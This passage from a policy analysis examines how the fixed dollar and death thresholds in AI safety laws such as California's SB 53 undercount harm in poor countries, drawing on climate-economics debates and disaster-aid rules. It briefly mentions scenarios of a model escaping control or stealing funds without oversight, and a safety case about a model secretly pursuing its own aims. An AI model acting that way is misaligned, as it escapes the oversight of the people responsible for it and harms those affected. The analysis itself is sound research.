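That argument depends on who pays. If a foreign company causes the risk and pays the $50, the villagers gain safety at no cost, so a higher value serves them better. The villagers would probably prefer the $50 in cash, as a defender of unweighted values can point out. But if the low value leads officials to reject the measure, the villagers normally get neither the safety nor the cash.

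Economists have long had a formal defence for ignoring this problem. Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) note that such compensation is rare in practice. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the criterion is also logically flawed, because it can approve both a change and its reversal.

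In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi defends unweighted analysis, objecting that an analysis with weights no longer tests efficiency. On this view, governments should find the policies that produce the most value and then help poor people through taxes and benefits, which are better suited to that. This is a serious argument within a country that has a working tax system, but it is much weaker between countries, because no world government taxes people in Switzerland to pay benefits in Bangladesh.

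In 2003, Pearce accepted that weighting is unavoidable, since leaving weights out means giving every dollar a weight of one, but he objected to using weights for climate change alone. If a government counts a poor foreigner's dollar ten times when it sets climate policy, he argued, it has to do the same for foreign aid and trade. He cited a World Bank estimate that rich countries' protection of their farms and industries cost developing countries over $100 billion a year, twice what they received in aid. He also pointed out that the people climate policy would protect will probably be richer than today's poor, who could use the money now.

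The point about future incomes concerns timing, and weights can account for it because they also count a dollar for less when it goes to richer descendants. The demand for consistency is harder to meet, but it supports applying weights to aid and trade as much as it supports dropping them for the climate.

Those who favour weights argue that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* (2017), a reprint of a 1996 article by Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner, objects that economists commonly add up gains and losses "as if the utility of money were constant, but it is not". By 2014 the IPCC had accepted much of this. It concluded that ethical theories based on social welfare require distributional weights on monetary harms, and that few practical studies had used them properly. The main objection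 is that ε is an ethical choice that experts have no special authority to make. Advocates can reply that setting ε to zero, which means using no weights, is also an ethical choice, and that almost nobody defends it on its merits.

A third group starts with people instead of dollars. Under the unweighted 1995 values, preventing one death in the richest countries is worth as much as preventing 15 in the poorest. A government that used these values to choose between saving one Swiss person and 14 Bangladeshis at the same cost would save the Swiss person. The economists could fairly say that they were only reporting what people would pay, but anyone who adds the figures across countries and picks the policy with the larger total is using them to decide whose lives to save.

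Within the United States, government agencies don't give a banker's life a higher value than a cleaner's. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its 2023 estimate of climate damage, scaled the value of lives abroad to each country's income, so a Swiss life counted for about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change* compares the Kaldor–Hicks test, current American practice and weighting by welfare. All three use the same evidence on willingness to pay, and the paper treats the choice between them as a value judgement.

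*Valuing lives equally* proposes distributional weights based on the rules that all lives count equally and that the money value of a person's life should reflect that person's own preferences. Together, these rules imply weighting each person's losses in inverse proportion to their value of a statistical life (VSL). With the 1995 values, a dollar lost by a person in the poorest countries counts 15 times as much as a dollar lost by a person in the richest.

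That weight applies to everything the person loses, so a poor family's $1,000 house counts as much as a rich family's $15,000 house. The delegations in Geneva wanted instead to raise the value of poor people's lives and leave their other losses unchanged. If an analyst puts $1.5 million on a death in a poor country but counts a clinic, a school or a harvest at its local price, the analyst values safety 15 times as highly, relative to everything else, as the people there do. Weighting every loss preserves each person's own priorities and still values the lives equally.

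Valuing all lives equally ignores that saving a child usually adds more years of life than saving a 90-year-old, which most people think matters. Health economists therefore often count years of healthy life instead and value each year equally, whoever gains it. This is probably the better unit, but it gives less credit for saving people in countries where life expectancy is short, which critics consider unfair to people who are already disadvantaged.

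The right approach depends partly on the question. Unweighted willingness to pay is a good guide to how much of their own money people want to spend on their own safety. When outsiders cause a harm and the victims have no say, as in the climate case, it is a poor guide to how bad the harm is, and weighting all losses is the most defensible method.

### Carbon prices and American practice

Economists have put the most effort into weighting the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage to the world from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In December 2023 the EPA set it at $190. Prest and colleagues recalculated it with the weights that the federal government had just proposed, which divide the typical American income by a country's income and raise the result to the power of 1.4. A dollar lost in a country with a third of the typical American income then counts nearly five times as much as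 a dollar lost at that income.

Weighting raised the estimate almost eightfold. The weighted cost ranged from $400 to more than $1,300 a tonne, depending on how much the analyst discounts the well-being of future generations. A power between 1 and 1.5 raised the cost by a factor of about 4 to 10, and a power of 2 raised it by a factor of more than 25. The weights used each country's average income, so poor people in rich countries got no extra weight. Prest and colleagues expect that including inequality within countries would raise the cost further.

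Part of the increase comes from the reference income. More than 90% of the world's people have less than the typical American, so nearly all the weights are above one. With the world average as the reference and a power of one, weighting raised Pearce's total from $322 billion to $390 billion. If he had used the rich countries' income instead, the same losses would have come to about $1,170 billion. Prest and colleagues justify the American reference by arguing that Americans pay for American climate rules, so the benefits have to be in the same units as those costs. That is correct, but the $1,300 figure is incomplete without its reference income.

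American agencies had little time to use income weights. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews major federal regulations, revised *Circular A-4*, its guide to weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The new version allowed but did not require agencies to apply income weights, and gave little guidance on when they should. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the experts OMB consulted on the draft thought its approach to distribution was ill-advised.

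President Trump rescinded the revision in January 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025), and the same order restored the 2003 version. Another order directed agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) replaced the 2023 text of a companion guide on federal programmes with a 1992 version. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft, still supports a revision, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

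Germany and Britain have gone further. Prest and colleagues reported in 2024 that Germany's official cost of carbon used equity weights, with German income as the reference. Britain's Treasury recommended weights in its 2003 guidance on appraising public spending, though Pearce thought the text seemed to apply them only to income differences within the United Kingdom. US agencies working under the 2003 circular often described in words who would gain or lose from a rule, but never used income weights in the calculation.

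## Does the 1995 argument apply to AI thresholds?

The American AI laws put no dollar value on a life. If they cover harm abroad, a developer counts 51 people killed in Dhaka the same way as 51 people killed in Zurich. The governments that blocked the IPCC's summary in Geneva wanted lives counted equally, which was the main point of the 1995 dispute.

The damage trigger also repeats a practice that the critics attacked. Developers add up dollars regardless of who lost them, most naturally at market exchange rates, which Kamal Nath had objected to in his letter. In terms of equity weights, the rule treats deaths as if the power were one, so every life counts the same, and property as if the power were zero, so every dollar counts the same.

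The bias works differently than it did in 1995. Fankhauser priced poor countries' losses low, but he did count them, and they made up a third of his total. Under a threshold, a harm either counts or it doesn't, so if an attack in the Gambia does $600 million of damage and hurts nobody, a developer can leave that scenario out of its risk assessment. On the other hand, nobody adds up the world's AI harms under SB 53 and compares the total with the cost of preventing them, which is the use of the climate figures that worried Meyer.

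The governments that objected in 1995 could hold up the IPCC's summary, but Bangladesh has no vote in California's legislature. Meyer and Cooper's complaint that climate change harms people who mostly did not cause it also applies to AI, because most people whom a model built in San Francisco might harm had no part in building it.

### Equal lives and unequal property

One way to make the two triggers consistent is to value every life equally from the start and use no weights. American agencies do this at home, with one VSL for all Americans and property at its market price, and the AI laws seem to apply the same custom to the world. But this assumes that someone on $620 a year would pay as much for a little more safety as an American would, which is plainly false. Agencies accept a milder version of that assumption because they want to treat Americans equally. A legislator who wants to treat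 people equally when counting deaths needs a reason not to do so when counting lost homes.

The economist James Tobin offered a possible reason in 1970. He argued that a society may want to distribute a few things equally and let income determine the rest, a view he called specific egalitarianism. Protection from violent death clearly belongs among those few things. But Tobin had in mind the necessities of life generally, and food and shelter are most of what very poor people own.

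A more familiar defence is that money can replace property but not a person. An owner who receives the price of a new house is roughly back where they started, so lawmakers can leave property damage to insurers and courts. This works best where the damage trigger is easiest to reach, because more owners there have insurance, as the earthquakes in Christchurch and Haiti showed.

The argument is better if it starts from the developer's ability to pay. A developer with $500 million of revenue could probably settle claims of $50 million but not of $1 billion. A fixed sum would then mark the point at which victims are likely to go unpaid, so that the law has to prevent the harm instead of leaving it to the courts. For that purpose, only the total claims matter, regardless of how many people were harmed. This seems right for victims who can sue and win, but farmers whose courts cannot reach the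 developer would go unpaid even after a $10 million loss.

### Which AI harms the bias affects

An engineered pandemic passes SB 53's death trigger whether its victims are rich or poor. If a pathogen kills one in 200 of the people it infects, 51 people will have died after about 10,000 infections. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trigger covers attacks orders of magnitude smaller than those that AI companies describe in their own thresholds for biological weapons. Victims' incomes also make no difference if a model escapes control and kills on a large scale.

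The answer is less clear for a biological attack on plants. The American maize crop is worth more than $50 billion a year, so a new disease that destroyed 2% of it would cause over $1 billion in damage and meet the damage trigger, though few people would eat less. If the disease instead destroyed the cassava that feeds five million people in a poor country, worth $60 per person, the damage would be $300 million, too little to meet that trigger. If more than 50 people later died of hunger, the event should meet the death trigger, but someone would have to show months afterwards that the disease caused those deaths. Until then, the event would not count under the law, even though five million people had lost their food.

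Attacks on power, payments or public records that hurt few people can meet the threshold only through the damage trigger. In their illustrative model of cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues divide attacks into ten kinds, and only two do more than $1 billion of harm per successful attack: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise of a whole country's systems, at $10 billion. Together they account for $30 billion of the $500 billion yearly total. If harm were proportional to produced capital per person, a $3 billion attack would do about $90 million of harm to the same number of people in India, and $44 million in a low-income country. The real gap is probably smaller, because imported equipment costs much the same everywhere, but the $90 million would have to be eleven times as large to reach the trigger. An attack in India that left residents without power and workers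 without wages could therefore fall below it.

The same problem is clearer with theft, because stolen money doesn't need to be valued. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which covered its customers' losses. If a model had done this without human oversight, the theft would have passed the damage trigger. A model could also break into a mobile-money network, the phone-based accounts that many East Africans use instead of banks, and take $30 from each of ten million people. At the average income in low-income countries, $30 is more than two weeks' earnings, but the total would be $300 million, which is below the trigger.

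Ordinary fraud falls outside the damage trigger everywhere. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. About $50 billion of this would come from phishing, common malware, business scams and ransomware against small firms, at $10,000 to $550,000 per successful attack. The estimate rests on their own assumptions, but no attack in that range is a billion-dollar incident in New York or Nairobi, so the single-incident rule excludes these victims regardless of their income.

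### How researchers convert deaths into dollars

Putting a price on lives becomes an issue again when researchers want to compare an attack that kills people with one that causes only financial losses. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They note, citing the US Department of Transportation, that a value of a statistical life (VSL) could convert between the two, but they call the conversion "contestable" and keep casualties as a separate measure.

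The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current VSL of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department adjusts this figure for American prices and incomes, so it is a VSL for Americans. At that value, 10,000 deaths come to $142 billion. At the $107,000 that Viscusi and Masterman calculated for low-income countries, they come to $1.07 billion, and 1,000 deaths come to $107 million, far below the damage trigger. A researcher who used local values to convert deaths to dollars in an AI risk model would raise the 1995 dispute again.

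SB 53's two thresholds also roughly match at the American VSL, but not at the low-income one. At $14.2 million per death, $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths, not far from 51. At the low-income VSL, it is equivalent to about 9,300. Nothing in the statute suggests that lawmakers derived one threshold from the other, and they don't have to match in an either-or rule.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explicitly equate deaths with dollar losses in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapt a method that engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents at nuclear plants and on spacecraft, and they define six levels of severity. They set the death tolls first, by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, and so on) and rounding, and then looked for equally severe amounts of other harms. The three lowest levels start at one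 death or $10 million, 20 deaths or $200 million, and 700 deaths or $7 billion, a constant rate of $10 million per death. They give no source for that rate, but it is close to the American VSL of 2017.

Level 4 breaks the pattern of $10 million a death. It pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million a death. The dollar figure is probably missing a zero, since the example given of a level 4 loss is $500 billion. Level 6 pairs 500 million deaths with $400 trillion. At $10 million a death, the dollar figure would be $5,000 trillion, more than forty times annual world output.

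The delegations in Geneva asked for one American value to be used for everyone, and this treats deaths in poor countries generously. The bias returns in the table's dollar losses. An attack that cost the Gambia $190 million, or nearly 8% of its yearly output, would fall in the lowest level, where the examples are a bad multi-car crash and a $20 million theft. The table's row for lost jobs lists 300 people out of work for a year alongside one death. Because that row counts people rather than wages, a garment worker in Dhaka counts as much as a banker in Zurich.

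Other researchers use both deaths and dollars as thresholds without claiming that they are equal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds, and showed each expert the others' reasons between rounds. They defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss. Treating these as equal would value each death at $100,000, the lowest figure in the 1995 dispute. At the American value of a statistical life (VSL), a million deaths would be valued at $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold.

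An expert who thought about money applied a much lower threshold than one who thought about deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that their measures may not be equivalent and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. This affects their main result, that 18 of the 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. A loss of $100 billion is about twice the cost of the Los Angeles fires, but it exceeds the annual output of nearly every low-income country.

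The exchange rate between deaths and dollars varies widely elsewhere too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind had not defined severe harm for that argument, and had written elsewhere that society should decide the question. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses economic impact as a stand-in for severity and puts the cost of human extinction at $487 trillion to $600 trillion, partly following the American judge Richard Posner. OpenAI's pairing of thousands of deaths with hundreds of billions of dollars gives only a rough rate, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier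 Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the wording "still vague".

| Scale | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| California, SB 53 | 51, including serious injuries | $1 billion | About $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
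| Review of DeepMind's safety case | 100 to 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Stix and colleagues, human extinction | About 8 billion | $487 trillion to $600 trillion | $60,000 to $75,000 |

Only Wisakanto and colleagues present their rate as a conversion, and the other rates are simple divisions. Each scale treats all deaths alike, so none repeats the unequal values placed on lives in 1995. But a low rate favours rich places, because a financial loss that only a large economy could suffer then ranks with a huge number of deaths. The severity scale of Stix and colleagues has a related problem at its lower end. They class an event as a "deviation" if it falls below an economic threshold the American government uses for national emergencies, and a disaster in a small economy is more likely to fall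 below it.

### The case for a fixed amount

Defenders of a fixed amount can say that a threshold is a tripwire, meant to catch events that need attention rather than to measure welfare or rank suffering. Anterola and colleagues describe their proposed cyber threshold as a tripwire and say it would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between using such a threshold to make a decision directly and using it only to inform one. SB 53 is closer to the second use, so a crude number does less harm there than it would in Anthropic's draft bill. But even a tripwire is badly placed if the worst non-lethal attack a small country could suffer would never set it off.

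Legislators also answer to their own residents, and a state may reasonably put harm at home first. That would justify counting only Californian losses, but it does not explain a law that counts a death in Dhaka in full and a house in Dhaka at a small fraction of a house in Malibu. It also does not explain the gap between Malibu and the Central Valley, since residents of both elect California's legislators. An old principle of international law holds that a state should not let its territory be used to do serious damage in another. An arbitration tribunal applied it in 1941, after fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. On that principle, what Californian companies do to people abroad is partly California's concern.

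The strongest practical argument for a single dollar threshold is that it is easy to check. A company, a regulator and a court can all read "one billion dollars" the same way, whereas a formula that includes incomes gives them more to dispute. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds because the data are poor and the need is urgent. They are right that a rough threshold is better than none.

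Setting a dollar threshold is easier than estimating the losses to compare with it. Those estimates are hardest to make in poor countries, where so many losses go unrecorded. Raman and colleagues also want thresholds to err on the side of safety when the evidence is thin. This is a reason not to use a figure that the places with the thinnest evidence can hardly reach.

Finally, the death trigger is a good backstop for events that kill people. It doesn't help the cassava farmers until someone has proved the deaths, and it doesn't help the mobile-money customers at all.

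In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that the backstop has a wider gap. They drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, applied them to ten incidents, some real and some variations on real ones, and compared the results with the wording of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They find that SB 53's numbers give clear trigger points but exclude incidents of "moderate but real severity", such as a breach that affects 10,000 users and does documented psychological harm, with fewer than 50 casualties and less than $1 billion of damage.

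They also object that SB 53 has no provision for adding up small incidents with a common cause. One of their ten cases is the sexual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image does limited harm, but the total is severe. EU rules do require financial firms to add up related computer failures, and the triggers include 100,000 affected clients or a loss of €100,000.

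Gomez and colleagues do not discuss income, and fixed dollar thresholds would exclude their 10,000 users in Switzerland as well as in Bangladesh. Such thresholds miss moderate harm everywhere, and in poor countries they also miss harm that is severe for the people who suffer it.

### Who has made the argument

No published work appears to argue directly that the dollar figures in AI thresholds favour rich places, but several come close. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) lists the justification of numerical thresholds as an open problem in companies' definitions of catastrophic risk. Raman and colleagues count severe harm to equality among the outcomes a threshold should prevent. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect the effects of advanced AI to fall disproportionately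 on countries with weak state institutions, although companies in richer countries are building most of it.

The argument therefore relies on the economics of climate change and disasters, and on calculations using wealth figures that the World Bank compiled for other purposes. AI researchers and lawmakers have not yet had to respond to it.

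## How could a threshold be adjusted, and at what cost?

Insurers, disaster agencies and financial regulators already set thresholds for places or firms of very different wealth. Their rules can be applied to the earlier example of two cities of one million people each, where an attack costs each victim a tenth of their assets, or $20,000 in the rich city and $500 in the poor one. The fixed $1 billion trigger would require 50,000 victims in the rich city and two million in the poor one.

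Some of these rules also depend on income and on the size of the country. Suppose the rich city is in a country of 50 million people who earn $40,000 a year, and the poor city is in a country of 20 million who earn $1,000 a year. Assets then equal five years' income in both, which roughly matches the World Bank's figures for produced capital.

### Amounts that vary with income

Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, runs one of the largest databases of natural disasters. *NatCatSERVICE* (Hedde, 2016) describes how its staff first adjust each loss for growth in prices or output since the event, then use the country's income group to rate the disaster's severity. In charts that Munich Re published over the next few years, a disaster in any country counted if it killed at least one person. A disaster without deaths counted only if its adjusted loss reached $100,000, $300,000,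 $1 million or $3 million, depending on which of the World Bank's four income groups the country belonged to.

The company counts deaths equally and adjusts financial losses for income. The same presentation uses a fixed threshold of $1.5 billion to pick out the costliest disasters of 2015 for a world map. A fixed threshold makes sense for an insurer that wants to know where the most money was lost.

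If California kept its $1 billion damage trigger for high-income countries and applied Munich Re's steps to the others, the trigger would be about $333 million in upper-middle-income countries, $100 million in lower-middle-income ones and $33 million in low-income ones. An attack on the poor city would then meet the trigger after affecting about 67,000 people.

The trigger jumps at each line between income groups. It would triple for a country whose income rises slightly above the line between low and lower-middle income, a little over $1,100 per person a year. Grouping by income also doesn't help small, fairly rich countries. Saint Kitts and Nevis, where a hurricane did damage worth 110% of GDP in 1998, is now a high-income country and would still need to lose $1 billion to reach the trigger.

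The EU Solidarity Fund, which helps European governments pay for disaster recovery, avoids the jumps by using a share of national income. It classes a natural disaster as "major" if direct damage exceeds €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of the country's gross national income, whichever is lower. The European Commission's *EU Solidarity Fund* (2024) lists 2024 thresholds of €92.9 million for Malta and €35.4 million for Montenegro, while Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Türkiye all reach the cap of €3.88 billion.

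If the threshold were 0.6% of national income, capped at SB 53's $1 billion, the rich city's trigger would stay at $1 billion, because 0.6% of its country's income is $12 billion. The poor city's trigger would fall to $120 million, which would take 240,000 victims to reach.

But the result depends on the size of the country as well as its income. If the poor city were the whole of a country of one million people, $6 million of damage, or 12,000 victims, would be enough. In an equally poor country of 200 million people, 0.6% of national income is $1.2 billion, so the $1 billion cap would apply and the city's attack would not count. The victims are equally poor and lose the same amount in both cases, so the rule treats countries equally but not people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has a national income below $100 million, so a loss of $600,000 would qualify there.

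The cap benefits large rich countries in a different way. It comes to about €46 per resident in Germany, while Romania's threshold is about €87, so Romania must lose more per resident than Germany before its government qualifies.

The share rule suits the fund, which exists to help governments that cannot cope alone, because €100 million is much harder for Malta to raise than for Germany. The rule works less well as a measure of how many people an event harmed, or how badly.

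The EU Solidarity Fund has a separate rule for regions, which deals with poor areas inside rich countries. The threshold is normally 1.5% of a region's GDP, and 1% in remote territories such as the French island of Mayotte. Cyclone Chido destroyed homes across Mayotte in December 2024 and killed at least 39 people. The European Commission accepted €3.6 billion of damage, according to its *2025 European Union Solidarity Fund Annual Report* (2026). That is less than the national cap of €3.96 billion for 2025, but more than a hundred times Mayotte's own threshold of €33.47 million. A similar rule in SB 53 would reduce the gap between Malibu and the Central Valley, which adjustments for national income cannot do.

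### Amounts per resident

When a US state asks for federal disaster aid, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) compares the estimated cost of emergency work and repairs to public facilities with a fixed amount per resident of the state. FEMA first set this amount at $1 in 1986, which it considered a reasonable share of income per person. FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020) reports that 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014 exceeded the amount for their state. FEMA also considers other factors, including insurance and local effects.

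According to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), the statewide amount rose to $2.01 per resident in October 2026. That is about $79 million for California and $1.2 million for Wyoming. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Countywide Per Capita Impact Indicator* (2025) set the county amount at $4.86 per resident for disasters from October 2025. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Damage Thresholds by County FY2026* lists a threshold of $29,825.82 for Iron County, which has 6,137 people.

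SB 53's $1 billion threshold is about $3 per US resident. A threshold of $3 per resident of the affected country would be $150 million in the rich city's country, reached at 7,500 victims, and $60 million in the poor city's country, reached at 120,000 victims. This rule adjusts for population but not income, so it reduces the bias here only because the poor country is smaller.

FEMA's amount has the same weakness inside the United States, since FEMA uses the same amount per resident for Mississippi and Massachusetts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the amount did not accurately reflect whether a state could recover on its own. It suggested considering total taxable resources, an estimate of everything a state could tax. In 2020 FEMA proposed to scale each state's amount by its total taxable resources and to adjust for the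 inflation it had ignored between 1986 and 1999.

That change has proved hard to make. FEMA and GAO both think the amounts are too low, but after heavy criticism FEMA has several times suspended plans to change how it judges the need for this aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). In May 2026, a council that President Trump set up to review the agency recommended a simpler approach, raising the amount from $1.94 to $2.99 to catch up with inflation, as the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* reports.

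For aid to individuals, FEMA accounts for a state's capacity by dividing the estimated cost by a measure of what the state can afford. FEMA publishes past approval rates so that states can judge their chances, but GAO found in 2025 that the published rates covered 2008 to 2016 and were lower than recent rates. Some states also complain that the procedure is opaque and misjudges what they can afford.

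Scaling an amount per resident by income turns it into a share of national income, which has the same problem in small countries. SB 53's $1 billion is about 0.003% of American output. The same share of the Gambia's output is about $80,000, too small a loss to count as a catastrophe. A rule based on income would therefore need a much larger share, which lawmakers would have to choose.

### Several triggers at once

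The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, insurers and other financial firms report major computer incidents. Most of its measures of an incident's size don't depend on money. Gomez and colleagues list some of the triggers: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a financial impact of more than €100,000.

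Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2024, an incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the triggers. Requiring both keeps a trivial loss from qualifying just because the firm is small. For example, a provider with 20,000 customers passes the client trigger when an incident affects just over 2,000 of them, but the incident must also last more than a day, cross a border or meet another trigger. However, a successful break-in that could lead to data losses is major without any other trigger if it affects critical services.

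Suppose everyone in each city uses one payment network, and the attack shuts it for two days. In both cities the incident becomes major once it affects just over 100,000 people. The €100,000 loss trigger is still easier to meet in the rich city, where six victims' losses would exceed it, than in the poor one, where it would take a couple of hundred. But the bias does little harm, because the number of clients affected and the length of the outage can make the incident major without that trigger.

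This design would be harder to use for AI, because a bank can look up how many of its customers lost service, but a developer in San Francisco cannot see who uses a payment network in Nairobi. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that escalation rules in general fail if their thresholds need data that nobody holds. DORA's triggers are also far too low for a catastrophe, because the law is meant to produce routine reports.

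For continuing harms such as fraud, Gomez and colleagues borrow another practice from finance, which is to compare losses with their normal level and respond to an abnormal rise. A doubling of fraud is then as visible in a poor country as in a rich one, and no one has to convert currencies. But this requires reliable records of the normal level, and for cybercrime Lukosiute and colleagues had to estimate much of that level by extrapolating from British and American surveys.

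### Measuring lost well-being

All these rules start with the value of what an event destroyed, which is the asset loss. *Unbreakable* (2017), a World Bank book by Stéphane Hallegatte and colleagues, instead estimates the well-being loss, meaning how much an event lowers people's living standards. Its method has four steps:

- estimate the assets that poor and non-poor people lose, given where they live and how strong their buildings are;
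- work out how much income they lose as a result, since a destroyed shop or broken road earns nothing until someone repairs it;
- subtract what savings, insurance and government payments replace, and add the cost of rebuilding, to find how much less people can consume;
- convert lost consumption into lost well-being, using the rule that a dollar matters more to a person who has fewer of them.

The last step uses a power of 1.5, so a small loss to a household that consumes a third of its country's average counts about five times as much as the same loss to an average household.

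Hallegatte and colleagues found that natural disasters in 117 countries cause well-being losses equivalent to a $520 billion fall in yearly consumption, 60% more than the asset losses of about $325 billion. The poorest fifth of people in each country suffer 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the well-being losses. On those figures, each dollar of assets lost by the poorest fifth corresponds to nearly $7 of lost well-being, compared with about 95 cents for everyone else.

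The method works well within a country but doesn't remove the bias between countries. Hallegatte and colleagues express each country's losses as an equal cut in consumption shared across its own population, so the reference is the average Malawian in Malawi and the average Swiss in Switzerland. Raising the losses in both cities by 60% gives $32 billion in the rich one and $800 million in the poor one, and the poor city's total is still below the trigger. Comparing the cities requires a single reference income for everyone. If that income is the rich city's $40,000, with a power of one, a dollar lost in the poor city counts as $40, and 50,000 victims are enough to reach the trigger in either city.

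Ilan Noy, an economist at Victoria University of Wellington, removes dollars from the total altogether. His *A Global Comprehensive Measure of the Impact of Natural Hazards and Disasters* (2016) adds three kinds of harm in years of life:

life-years lost = years lost through early deaths + (0.054 × 3 × people affected) + 0.25 × (damage ÷ income per person)

For deaths, Noy counts the years between each victim's age and a long life expectancy that is the same for everyone. For people who are injured or otherwise affected, he assumes that life is 5.4% worse for three years, using a weight taken from World Health Organization work on the burden of disease. The last term treats damage as lost work. Noy divides the damage by income per person to get the number of years an average person would have to work to replace what was destroyed, then counts a quarter of that because people spend only part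 of their time working.

If the attack hits everyone, the rich city loses $20 billion. Dividing by its income of $40,000 per person gives 500,000 years of income, and a quarter of that is 125,000 life-years. The poor city loses $500 million, and dividing by $1,000 gives the same 500,000 years of income and 125,000 life-years. The results are equal because people in both cities lost half a year's income each. Dividing by income is equivalent to using an equity weight with an exponent of one.

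Unlike SB 53, the index also combines deaths with damage. In the rich city's country, $1 billion of damage equals 6,250 life-years. An incident there that killed 45 people and did $900 million of damage would meet neither of SB 53's triggers. If each victim lost 50 years, the total would be 7,875 life-years, more than the 6,250 for $1 billion of damage alone.

The index's middle term, which counts affected people, is its weak part. One million affected people add 162,000 life-years, more than all the damage in either city, though the 5.4% weight comes from the anxiety of waiting for a medical diagnosis. Officials also differ widely in whom they call "affected". A threshold based on the index would need to define "affected" carefully or leave out the middle term.

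### Counting people, or lowering the amount

Lawmakers could also add a trigger based on the number of people harmed, such as more than 50,000 people losing their homes or going without water, power, medical care or access to their money for more than a week. It takes 50,000 victims to reach $1 billion in the rich city, and the same number would apply in the poor one. SB 53 already counts people for its death trigger, so developers would be familiar with the approach.

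This trigger needs a minimum duration, because otherwise many short power cuts would count as catastrophes. On 28 April 2025 a blackout cut power to most of Spain and Portugal, affecting more than 50 million people, but nearly all of them had electricity again by the next morning.

Counts of people and houses are also often easier to get than dollar losses where records are poor. Hedde ranks the information Munich Re receives in five levels by its value for estimating dollar losses, from insurance claims at the top to a bare description of the event at the bottom. Even that lowest level can include the number of houses damaged, which is almost exactly the data required for this trigger.

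The trigger would still miss theft. If a model took $30 from each of ten million mobile-money customers, nobody would lose their home or go a week without a service. Adding food to the list would cover the five million people who depended on the cassava crop, but it would make the definition harder to apply.

Lowering the damage trigger to $100 million would cover both cases, each of which involves a $300 million loss. The poor city would then reach the trigger after 200,000 victims instead of two million, but the rich city would reach it after 5,000, so the ratio would still be 40 to 1. The attack on Indian infrastructure, estimated earlier at $90 million of harm, would still fall short. For 50,000 victims to be enough in the poor city, lawmakers would have to set the trigger at $25 million, which the rich city would reach after 1,250 victims.

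The table shows how many people the attack must hit under each rule, assuming the attack also cuts victims off from payments for more than a week.

| Rule | Rich city | Poor city | Does an attack on everyone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion everywhere (SB 53) | 50,000 | 2 million | Rich city only |
| $100 million everywhere | 5,000 | 200,000 | Both |
| $1 billion to $33 million, by income group (Munich Re's steps) | 50,000 | 67,000 | Both |
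| $1 billion or 0.6% of national income, whichever is lower (EU Solidarity Fund's share) | 50,000 | 240,000 | Both |
| $3 per resident of the country (FEMA's method) | 7,500 | 120,000 | Both |
| More than 10% of a service's clients, or 100,000 (DORA), for over a day | 100,000 | 100,000 | Both |
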